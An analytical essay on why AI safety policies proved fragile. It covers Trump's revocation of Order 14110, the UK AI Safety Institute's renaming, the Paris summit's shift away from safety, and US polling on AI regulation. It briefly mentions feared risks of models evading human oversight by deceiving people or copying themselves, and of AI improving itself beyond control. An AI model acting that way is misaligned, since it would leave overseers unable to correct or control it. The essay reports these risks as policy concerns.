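Foster's main example is cannabis. In 2009 Obama's Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prioritise medical cannabis cases. After Colorado and Washington State voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, the department issued another memo that left most enforcement to the states. Shops opened, bringing jobs and tax revenue, and the industry began to spend heavily on lobbying. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the memos. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not supported legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking 20 Justice Department nominations. After three months the administration promised to leave Colorado's industry alone. Two years after Sessions's decision, federal prosecutors had not visibly resumed enforcement.

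The contrasting example is a rule against giving American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since Reagan introduced it, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have restored it. A lack of organised support cannot explain these reversals, because abortion has some of the largest and best organised followings in American politics, on both sides. But the money goes to organisations abroad, and neither version of the rule gives anyone in the United States a business or a job to defend.

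Foster chose these two cases to illustrate the model, and two cases cannot show how often feedback saves an order. But they suggest that the policy of leaving state-approved cannabis alone outlasted the memos because it had created people who would lose out if it ended, including voters in a Republican senator's state.

### What the research predicts for Order 14110

When Trump took office in January 2025, nearly every condition in this research pointed towards revocation.

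| Account | Condition | Order 14110 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrower | New president disagrees with the old one | Trump followed Biden | Revoke |
| Thrower | Signed while the other party held part of Congress | Republicans held the House in October 2023 | Keep |
| *Between Two Fires* | President's party controls Congress | Republicans held both chambers | Revoke |
| *Between Two Fires* | Order is long and in the news | 36 pages and wide coverage | Revoke |
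| *Between Two Fires* | President is unpopular | 48 per cent disapproved of Trump | Unclear |
| Lowande and Poznansky | Outcomes are hard to undo | Mostly tasks, reports and rules | Revoke |
| Foster | Order strengthens its supporters | Little sign of this in fifteen months | Revoke |

Thrower expected many reversals. Before the inauguration, she told the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, that the new Congress had little incentive to constrain Trump. She also said that presidents keep some of their predecessors' orders because these may add to their powers or help their own plans. This fits Trump's decision to leave Biden's order on data centres in force until July 2025, when he revoked it and signed his own. Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, whereas Thrower found that, on average, an order goes about five years before a president first amends or supersedes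 it and up to thirteen before one revokes it.

Trump's popularity is harder to interpret, because he was unpopular compared with other new presidents but popular by his own standards. Gallup's *Trump's Inaugural Approval Rating Is Historically Low Again* (2025) reported that 48 per cent of Americans disapproved of him in his first full week, a record for a newly inaugurated president. In Thrower's data, 46 per cent disapproval marks a fairly unpopular president, so with a friendly Congress Trump should have been cautious. But Thrower's calculations allow for lasting differences between presidents, so they mostly compare each president's better and worse years. Trump's approval of 47 per cent was close to his personal best of 49. Only 37 per cent of Americans thought he was tackling the country's problems too fast, compared with 47 per cent in 2017, although he had signed far more directives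 this time.

Lowande and Poznansky's account fits what happened to the parts of the order. The reporting requirement stopped because it depended on officials continuing to enforce it, while the guidance that agencies had already published stayed available. By their criteria, the order would probably have counted as easy to reverse, because it mainly asked agencies to write or plan things. Biden's order might have had a more lasting effect if the safety reports had been public rather than confidential, since Trump could not have made them secret again.

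In Foster's terms, the advocates of 2023 were a group too weak to get a law, and the order did little to strengthen them because nobody's livelihood came to depend on it. The US AI Safety Institute was more like the cannabis shops, because companies that worked with it lobbied to keep it, and it survived under another name. The model also suggests that a public movement strong enough in 2023 to defend the order against a hostile president and Congress would probably have been strong enough to get a statute in the first place. A weaker movement could have grown strong enough by 2025, but the order itself would have had to help it grow, and it had only fifteen months to do so. The cannabis industry had more than five years between the 2012 votes and Sessions's decision.

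None of these studies accounts for campaign promises, and Trump had been promising to revoke the order since December 2023. Their data also come from a period when new presidents revoked fewer orders. Lowande and Poznansky found that a change of party raised the chance of revocation in the next term by about 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 11 per cent. Based on history alone, the risk for an order like 14110 would therefore be below 20 per cent. In 2017 Trump began by revoking eleven of Obama's orders. In 2025 he revoked 78 presidential actions on his first day, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced 19 more in March. By the Washington Times's (2026) count, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders within a year, or about 64 per cent. Even a typical Biden order, with no promise against it and no link to AI, was therefore more likely than not to be revoked.

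## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

Order 14110 had a text that Trump had to cancel formally, whereas no law set out what the UK AI Safety Institute had to do. Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, his technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the government would publish a paper on the institute's functions that day. That paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), went to Parliament "by Command", which means that ministers gave it to members to read and did not need their approval.

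The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, a division of a ministry whose civil servants work under the secretary of state. A minister can rename a directorate or change its tasks without consulting Parliament, though MPs can question the minister afterwards or pass a law that fixes the directorate's remit. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has much firmer protection because Parliament wrote its duties into an Act, and a minister who wanted to remove one would normally have to ask Parliament to change that Act.

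Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, used this power on 14 February 2025, when he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He informed Parliament ten days later in a written statement, which involves no debate or vote, and wrote the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee that scrutinised his department.

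### The old remit and the new one

Kyle's accounts of the change do not quite agree. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes him promising at the launch that the institute's work "won't change", then immediately referring to its "renewed focus". In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations" and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is hard to see what he needed to bring into line if the institute had always put security first.

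Officials had described a broader remit in 2023 and 2024. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed four areas of work in *National Institutions for AI Safety*: misuse, societal impacts, systems safety and security, and loss of control. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, told a House of Commons committee that the government saw bias, discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation as "dimensions of safety". By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

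| Subject | Before February 2025 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Part of the work on misuse | Main focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Crime was a smaller part of the remit | New criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office |
| Bias | Part of the work on societal impacts | Dropped, with other programmes in the department to cover it |
| Freedom of speech | Misinformation was part of the work on societal impacts | Dropped |
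| Loss of human control over AI | One of four areas | Kept, as a risk of "tomorrow" |
| Whether safety measures work | One of four areas | Not mentioned |
| Choice of models to test | The most advanced models, before and after release | Models from any country, open or closed |

The criminal misuse team was the main addition. Its first subjects included preventing abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools built for that purpose. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models are those that developers let anyone download. He praised American companies for taking security seriously, so the instruction seems to have been aimed at developers elsewhere. Lutnick gave the American centre, CAISI, a similar task four months later.

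Kyle sent the work on bias to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and to its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the AI they adopt. Neither is the same as having government scientists test the most powerful models for bias before their public release, and Kyle did not name anyone else who would do that.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A new Sovereign AI unit, separate from the institute, had negotiated it. Anthropic would look at how Claude could improve public services, and the government would use the company's data on how people use AI at work to plan for changes in jobs. The two sides published no financial terms. Ministers said they wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's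 chief executive, said in the announcement that the company would keep working with the institute to evaluate models, so the government was becoming a partner of a company whose products it tested.

### Whether it was a reversal

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether ministers still had any plan for harms they had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

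The renamed institute was to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory as AI companies were beginning to sell their models to armed forces. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of officials investigating the dangers of these sales. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get such systems approved before they were ready, and said that evaluators had to be insulated from industry partnerships.

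Some observers thought the institute had also abandoned its work on the risk of AI escaping human control. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), Meyer wrote that it "no longer appears to be focusing" on this risk and interpreted the whole change as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. This was a reasonable reading at the time. The announcement focused on criminals and hostile states, Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in his Munich speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

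Ten days later Kyle told Onwurah and Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Even if he wanted to please Washington, he kept a concern that Lutnick would later leave out of his examples of CAISI's work.

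The renaming took little away from the people who had lobbied for the institute because they feared catastrophe. For those who cared about discrimination and misinformation, it was a reversal, and Kyle's claim that the work would not change was wrong. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since it was a taskforce, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". That may fairly describe how most of its staff spent their time, but Sunak's government had also asked it to work on social harms, and the institute had hired a research director and invited grant applications for that work.

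Kyle cited no survey for his claim about public expectations. People plausibly expect a government AI institute to work on weapons and crime, which may be all he meant, but they could also want it to keep looking for bias. The same person can want protection from terrorists who use chatbots and from software that wrongly flags her benefit claim as fraud. Birtwistle predicted that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, but neither he nor Kyle showed whether the public preferred the old remit or the new one.

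The people who spoke up for the dropped work came from a research institute and a fact-checking charity. The Independent, Computer Weekly and Meyer quoted no MP, trade union or anti-discrimination group. Such groups may have protested without reaching the press, but they had little reason to notice the change. People harmed by a biased system would complain to the employer or benefits office that used it. Few would have known that a team in London was studying bias in the underlying models, and the team had not yet produced anything whose loss they would notice.

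The security work, by contrast, gained the institute allies inside the government. The Home Office, the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre became its partners, each with its own use for the institute's tests. A minister who wanted to close the institute would have to explain the decision to colleagues responsible for policing and defence, although these partners are not a public constituency. In early December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

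### The institute since the renaming

The institute has grown under its new name. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said it had "over a hundred" technical staff, compared with 23 researchers in early 2024. Later that month the government promised it an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is more than the taskforce it grew from had at the start.

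Ministers have also moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The AI Safety Institute's stated mission, on its old *About us* page, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways to reduce them. The new wording does not mention crime or national security, and it does not exclude research on bias.

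Loss of control, which Kyle had left to the last paragraph of his letter, has become one of the institute's most prominent subjects. By late November 2026, no minister had rejected the doomsayers on the institute's behalf for some time. Its directors wrote to the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, that month about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. His first proposed guardrail, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI "does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

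Some research on social effects has survived too. The institute ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. Meyer had listed the manipulation of public opinion among the subjects that Sunak gave the institute, so this work continues part of the old remit. It also comes close to the free speech questions that Kyle ruled out. The institute's staff also compared the hacking abilities of open models with those of closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The work featured on the institute's website does not include research on bias.

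Khlaaf's worry about partnerships has become more pressing. Britain is planning an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in model credits, and Google DeepMind has signed a wider research agreement with the institute itself. So far the institute does not seem to have become lenient with the companies. Constantin reports that the institute found that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours.

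The companies still decide whether the institute sees their models early. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give early access, disclose an incident, or act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than the company's.

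### The bill that never came

A law could have settled the institute's remit and its access to models, but by December 2026 Labour had still not passed the one it promised before the election.

Ministers wavered over the question throughout that autumn. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that he was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". Yet at the Labour conference soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. It lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system, he said, and its copyright law made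 it illegal to train a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The copyright argument also does little to protect British users from models that companies train abroad, which include nearly all the most advanced ones. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

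In October the government took a smaller step, proposing an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as finding out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing them from happening again, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She complained that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. The power would apply where an energy company or data centre relied on a model, so it would not be a general duty to submit models for testing before release. At the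 end of November the bill had still not passed.

On 18 November Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt the release of a dangerous one, and made recommendations on each. The government chose to seek an international agreement first. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use it to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that domestic legislation would have to wait for the agreement.

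On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. He mainly feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Officials had reasoned in much the same way about model weights in 2023. The voluntary arrangement that got the institute started has become a reason for not giving it legal powers.

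Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU's AI law may explain part of the difference, but companies were already holding some models back from Britain, which has no such law. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. For now, a minister could end the institute's research on loss of control the way Kyle ended its work on bias, with an announcement and a letter to a committee.

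## The change of agenda at the Paris summit

Peter Kyle had to announce a new remit before the British institute could drop its work on bias, but Emmanuel Macron, the French president, could move safety off the centre of the AI summits without cancelling anything. The series has no treaty, secretariat or standing agenda. The host government picks each meeting's name, subjects and guests, and drafts the text that leaders sign at the end.

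On the opening day at Bletchley, participants confirmed South Korea and then France as the next hosts, according to the UK government (2023). In the declaration, they also promised to work through "future international AI Safety Summits", but they did not specify what those summits had to discuss. UN climate conferences also move from country to country, but they rest on a treaty and a permanent secretariat prepares them, so a host has to discuss emissions even if it would rather not.

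### From Bletchley to Seoul to Paris

The agenda had started to widen before France took over. The hosts of the Seoul meeting in May 2024 left "safety" out of its title and listed innovation and inclusivity as priorities equal to safety. But the ministers went further on safety than their governments had at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

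The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such a risk would become severe unless someone reduced it. A threshold might be how much help with a nerve agent a model could give an amateur before its maker had to add safeguards. The ministers set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the French summit.

The ministers were already calling that meeting the AI Action Summit. France had therefore chosen the new name more than five months before Trump won his second election, so American pressure cannot explain it. Macron wanted optimism and investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Sunak had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. Macron brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which suited a host looking for investors but made agreement much harder. His AI envoy, Anne Bouverot,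 said in an AFP story carried by The News International that the French did not want to spend the time "talking only about the risks".

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the objectives as wide access to reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI adds two influences from outside the government: advocates of open-source AI had been winning the argument against closed systems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, which made Europeans more eager to compete.

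| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm, deliberate or not | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | None; only risks to "information integrity" |
| Testing | Safety tests by developers; better tools for governments | Outside evaluations; shared guidelines | None; "audit" is one item for a new platform |
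| Thresholds | None | Proposals due before the French summit | None |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

Whether anyone kept a Seoul pledge depended on who had to act. Sixteen companies had promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would measure their models' risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. The UK government announced at the time that they had also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds. CSIS found that many of them had complied. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Britain added more signatories three days before the Paris summit opened. The scientists led by Yoshua Bengio also delivered the International AI Safety Report a week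 before the summit, as the ministers had asked.

The governments did not keep their own pledge on thresholds, which required ministers to agree with one another. Companies and scientists could finish their work without such an agreement. Nobody was responsible for reminding the ministers. A secretariat would at least have put the overdue proposals on the Paris agenda, where ministers would have had to explain the delay.

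### The statement and the speeches

Days before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a draft of the closing statement, dated 30 January. Transformer's *Leaked* points out that the draft had neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The French left the text unchanged in the final version, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

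The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists six priorities, including access to AI for poorer countries, good jobs and sustainability. The concrete results were a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory to study AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on work. On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments.

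Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, attended the summit and wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. Participants hurriedly arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss security threats and company safety plans. Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

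Investment announcements took the main stage. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and joked that France, with its nuclear electricity, could "plug, baby, plug" instead of following Trump's call to "drill, baby, drill". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion programme for Europe, of which companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion. Even so, Fortune (2025) described the talk on the sidelines as sobering because Europe was so far behind. Macron still defended regulation, and *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (BBC) quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

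JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on 11 February, on his first foreign trip in office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs for workers.

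Vance attacked the EU's laws on online content and data protection, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments while China's vice-premier sat a few yards away. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025), but that caveat got less attention. He left before von der Leyen spoke.

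### Two refusals

Counts of the signatories range from 57 to 61, partly because the French expected more countries to join after the summit closed. The Canadian list has 60 entries. It is missing six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. China, the other leading AI power, signed the weaker Paris text, although it had attended the Seoul meeting without signing the ministers' statement.

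The Law Gazette noted that the Americans gave no official reason for not signing the statement. CSIS reports that they disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that they had demanded a statement with no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If they did, the demand had little effect. The final text covers the environment and the UN at length, and the French had already left existential risk out of the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. Given Bouverot's views, the French probably needed no persuading to omit it.

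British officials, by contrast, thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer five months later and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text. Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. A British government source quoted by PYMNTS complained of wording that Britain had been unable to change.

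It is unclear whether this was the real reason. Keir Starmer's spokesperson said Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more kindly, that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley.

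Britain's stated reason fits the text, which hardly touches on security. But neither the spokespeople nor Twycross revealed what wording Britain wanted, so outsiders cannot tell how much stronger it would have been. Kyle renamed the British institute that same week, and he would have made the same decision whether he wanted to please Washington or wanted more about security.

The refusals to sign did little harm to AI safety, because two more signatures would not have put testing or thresholds back in the text. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had called on countries not to sign. The setback for safety advocates came months earlier, when France decided the summit's purpose.

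### Critics and defenders of the new agenda

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". In his statement on the company's website, he asked governments to enforce the transparency of the safety plans companies had published and to support testing by outside evaluators. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the text was a step backwards and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. That could be true of Britain, but it is hard to believe of the United States. The companies had done little to draw attention to safety at the summit. CSIS notes that none of those that had met their Seoul pledges presented its safety plan at the official event, where they showed off new products.

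Others thought Macron had corrected a mistake. The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the shift from existential threats to more widely shared concerns. A commentary in Tech Policy Press went further, calling those threats far-fetched and criticising Britain and the United States for not signing the summit's declaration, arguing that their signatures would have helped make the change permanent.

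The broader agenda did not gain much either, which weakens this defence. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought the text neglected real harms such as bias and breaches of privacy. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that, on fundamental rights, signatories had "just committed to talking more". She had more hope for the energy observatory.

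Organised interests were better represented in Paris than safety campaigners. The list of supporters in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, but no group devoted to catastrophic risk. Consumer groups have members across Europe, and their concerns got into the text. But the text only mentions consumer protection in a list of topics for "global reflection", which suggests that a constituency can get its concerns into a summit statement without securing a commitment.

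### After Paris

CSIS reported that some European officials were so disappointed that they considered asking for no more summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that trying to steer the next one back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would water down all of them. He wanted the few countries with advanced AI to have a separate channel in which specialists could work on security. He also admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

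Singapore tried something like this in April 2025, when it hosted a conference of researchers on AI safety. Tegmark, who contributed to the conference's report, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety. But the Singapore meeting was a scientific exchange, and the agreement he praised did not bind any government.

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The summit kept the themes of development and access that had been prominent in Paris. Britain and the United States both endorsed the closing declaration this time, but it was again voluntary. Bengio's team published a second International AI Safety Report shortly before the meeting. The report has continued through two changes of agenda, probably because experts write it and an uninterested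 host can sideline it without stopping the next edition.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a new declaration that set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. In Seoul, 27 governments had set a date for proposing risk thresholds.

### Whose voters?

Members of the public who supported AI safety would have had trouble punishing the politician responsible. Macron decided what the Paris summit was about, and only French voters elect the French president. The constitution barred him from standing again in 2027, so even they could do little to him beyond voting against his party. British or Indian campaigners could press only a government that had been invited. The British government objected to the text, failed to get the wording changed and did not sign, but 60 others did.

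Campaigners have influenced this kind of summit before. The G8, a group of large economies, also had no treaty or secretariat. In May 1998 tens of thousands of supporters of Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel poor countries' debts, formed a human chain in Birmingham while the G8 leaders met nearby. A year later, in Cologne, the leaders agreed on a larger programme of debt relief. The campaign had branches in many of the creditor countries, backed by churches and aid charities, so several leaders had heard the demand from their own voters before they arrived. Some of their governments already favoured debt relief, and the protest may only have hurried them along.

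The G8 governments were also the main lenders, so they could cancel the debts themselves. An equivalent campaign on AI would most need members in the United States, where most of the leading companies are, and it could hardly organise against the government in China. It would also have to win again every time the summit moved to a new host, whereas a domestic law does not depend on who hosts the next summit.

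Voters did have one practical way to intervene, through their members of parliament. Ministers from 27 countries had promised to work on thresholds before the French summit, and in most of those countries a member could have asked what had become of the proposals. This needed only a few dozen people in each country who knew about the promise and kept asking about it through the autumn of 2024. The loudest complaints about the missing thresholds came after the draft leaked, days before the summit.

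## Why majority support for AI regulation carried little weight in 2025

The US advocates who lost in early 2025 had far more supporters than the few dozen people needed to keep asking about thresholds. Since 2023, polls had found majorities for stricter AI rules among both Republicans and Democrats. Trump still revoked Executive Order 14110, with no visible effect on his popularity.

### What Americans told pollsters

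The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the spread of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 51 per cent in 2024, before the repeal, and 50 per cent in 2025, after it. In both years about one person in ten was more excited than concerned. In 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

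In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose "not far enough" and 21 per cent chose "too far", while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Gallup found a larger majority in late April and early May 2025, when it asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty per cent said it should, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. Nine per cent preferred to develop AI quickly with fewer rules.

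Americans were less hostile to AI itself. In 2025 only 31 per cent told Gallup and Bentley University that it did more harm than good, according to Semafor. *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found mixed evidence on whether people felt positive or negative overall. But people can like AI and still want it regulated. ScienceBlog reports that in a 2026 survey, 43 per cent of those who expected AI to do the country a great deal of good still thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

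None of these questions mentioned Order 14110, the reports it required or the plan to revoke it.

### What they called the country's biggest problem

Gallup also tracks what is already on people's minds. Nearly every month its interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. Gallup (2025) put this question to 1,002 adults by telephone between 3 and 16 March 2025. It had no separate category for AI. The closest was "advancement of computers/technology", which would also include complaints about phones or social media. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of people gave such an answer in each of January, February and March, or about five people at most in a sample of that size.

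| Answer (per cent) | January 2025 | March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 23 | 27 | 28 |
| The economy in general | 14 | 19 | 11 |
| Immigration | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Cost of living | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Abortion | 2 | under 0.5 | 1 |
| Guns | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Care for the elderly, including Medicare | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

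Pew Research Center's *Americans Continue to View Several Economic Issues as Top National Problems* (2025) also put the economy first in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Even people who followed AI closely seem to have expected more public attention than it got. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimate for Gallup's technology category at the end of 2025 was 1.15 per cent, but the category was still under 0.5 per cent in January 2026.

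Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, scored as low as technology on Gallup's question, but no president would think he could cancel it as one item in a list of 78. Tens of millions of people use it and would find out within days. A low score therefore means only that people are not thinking about an issue now. They may start to if someone threatens a policy whose loss they would feel. This may be why Thrower found no clear link between the same measure and the orders that presidents revoke.

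### From an opinion to a lost vote

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters punish a politician only when they can trace something they dislike to that politician's actions. Similarly, public support for a policy makes ending it politically risky only when voters can trace the decision to the politicians who made it.

A president who revokes a policy loses the vote of someone who liked it only if several conditions are met. The voter has to know that the policy existed and hear that it was revoked. She has to blame the president rather than Congress, the companies or government in general. The revocation has to matter more to her than the price of groceries or whatever else would have decided her vote. Finally, the ballot has to include a rival who would do better, and she must not have been planning to vote for that rival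 already.

The numbers below are invented. They describe an election with a million voters, 75 per cent of whom support the policy.

| Step | Share who get through it | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Support the policy | 75% | 750,000 |
| Know that it exists | 10% | 75,000 |
| Notice its removal | 40% | 30,000 |
| Blame the president | 50% | 15,000 |
| Care enough to change their vote | 10% | 1,500 |
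| Have a rival to switch to | 50% | 750 |

In this example, the president's decision puts 750 votes at risk, or 0.075 per cent of the total. Raising support for the policy from 75 to 90 per cent would put only another 150 votes at risk, whereas doubling the share of people who know about the policy would add 750.

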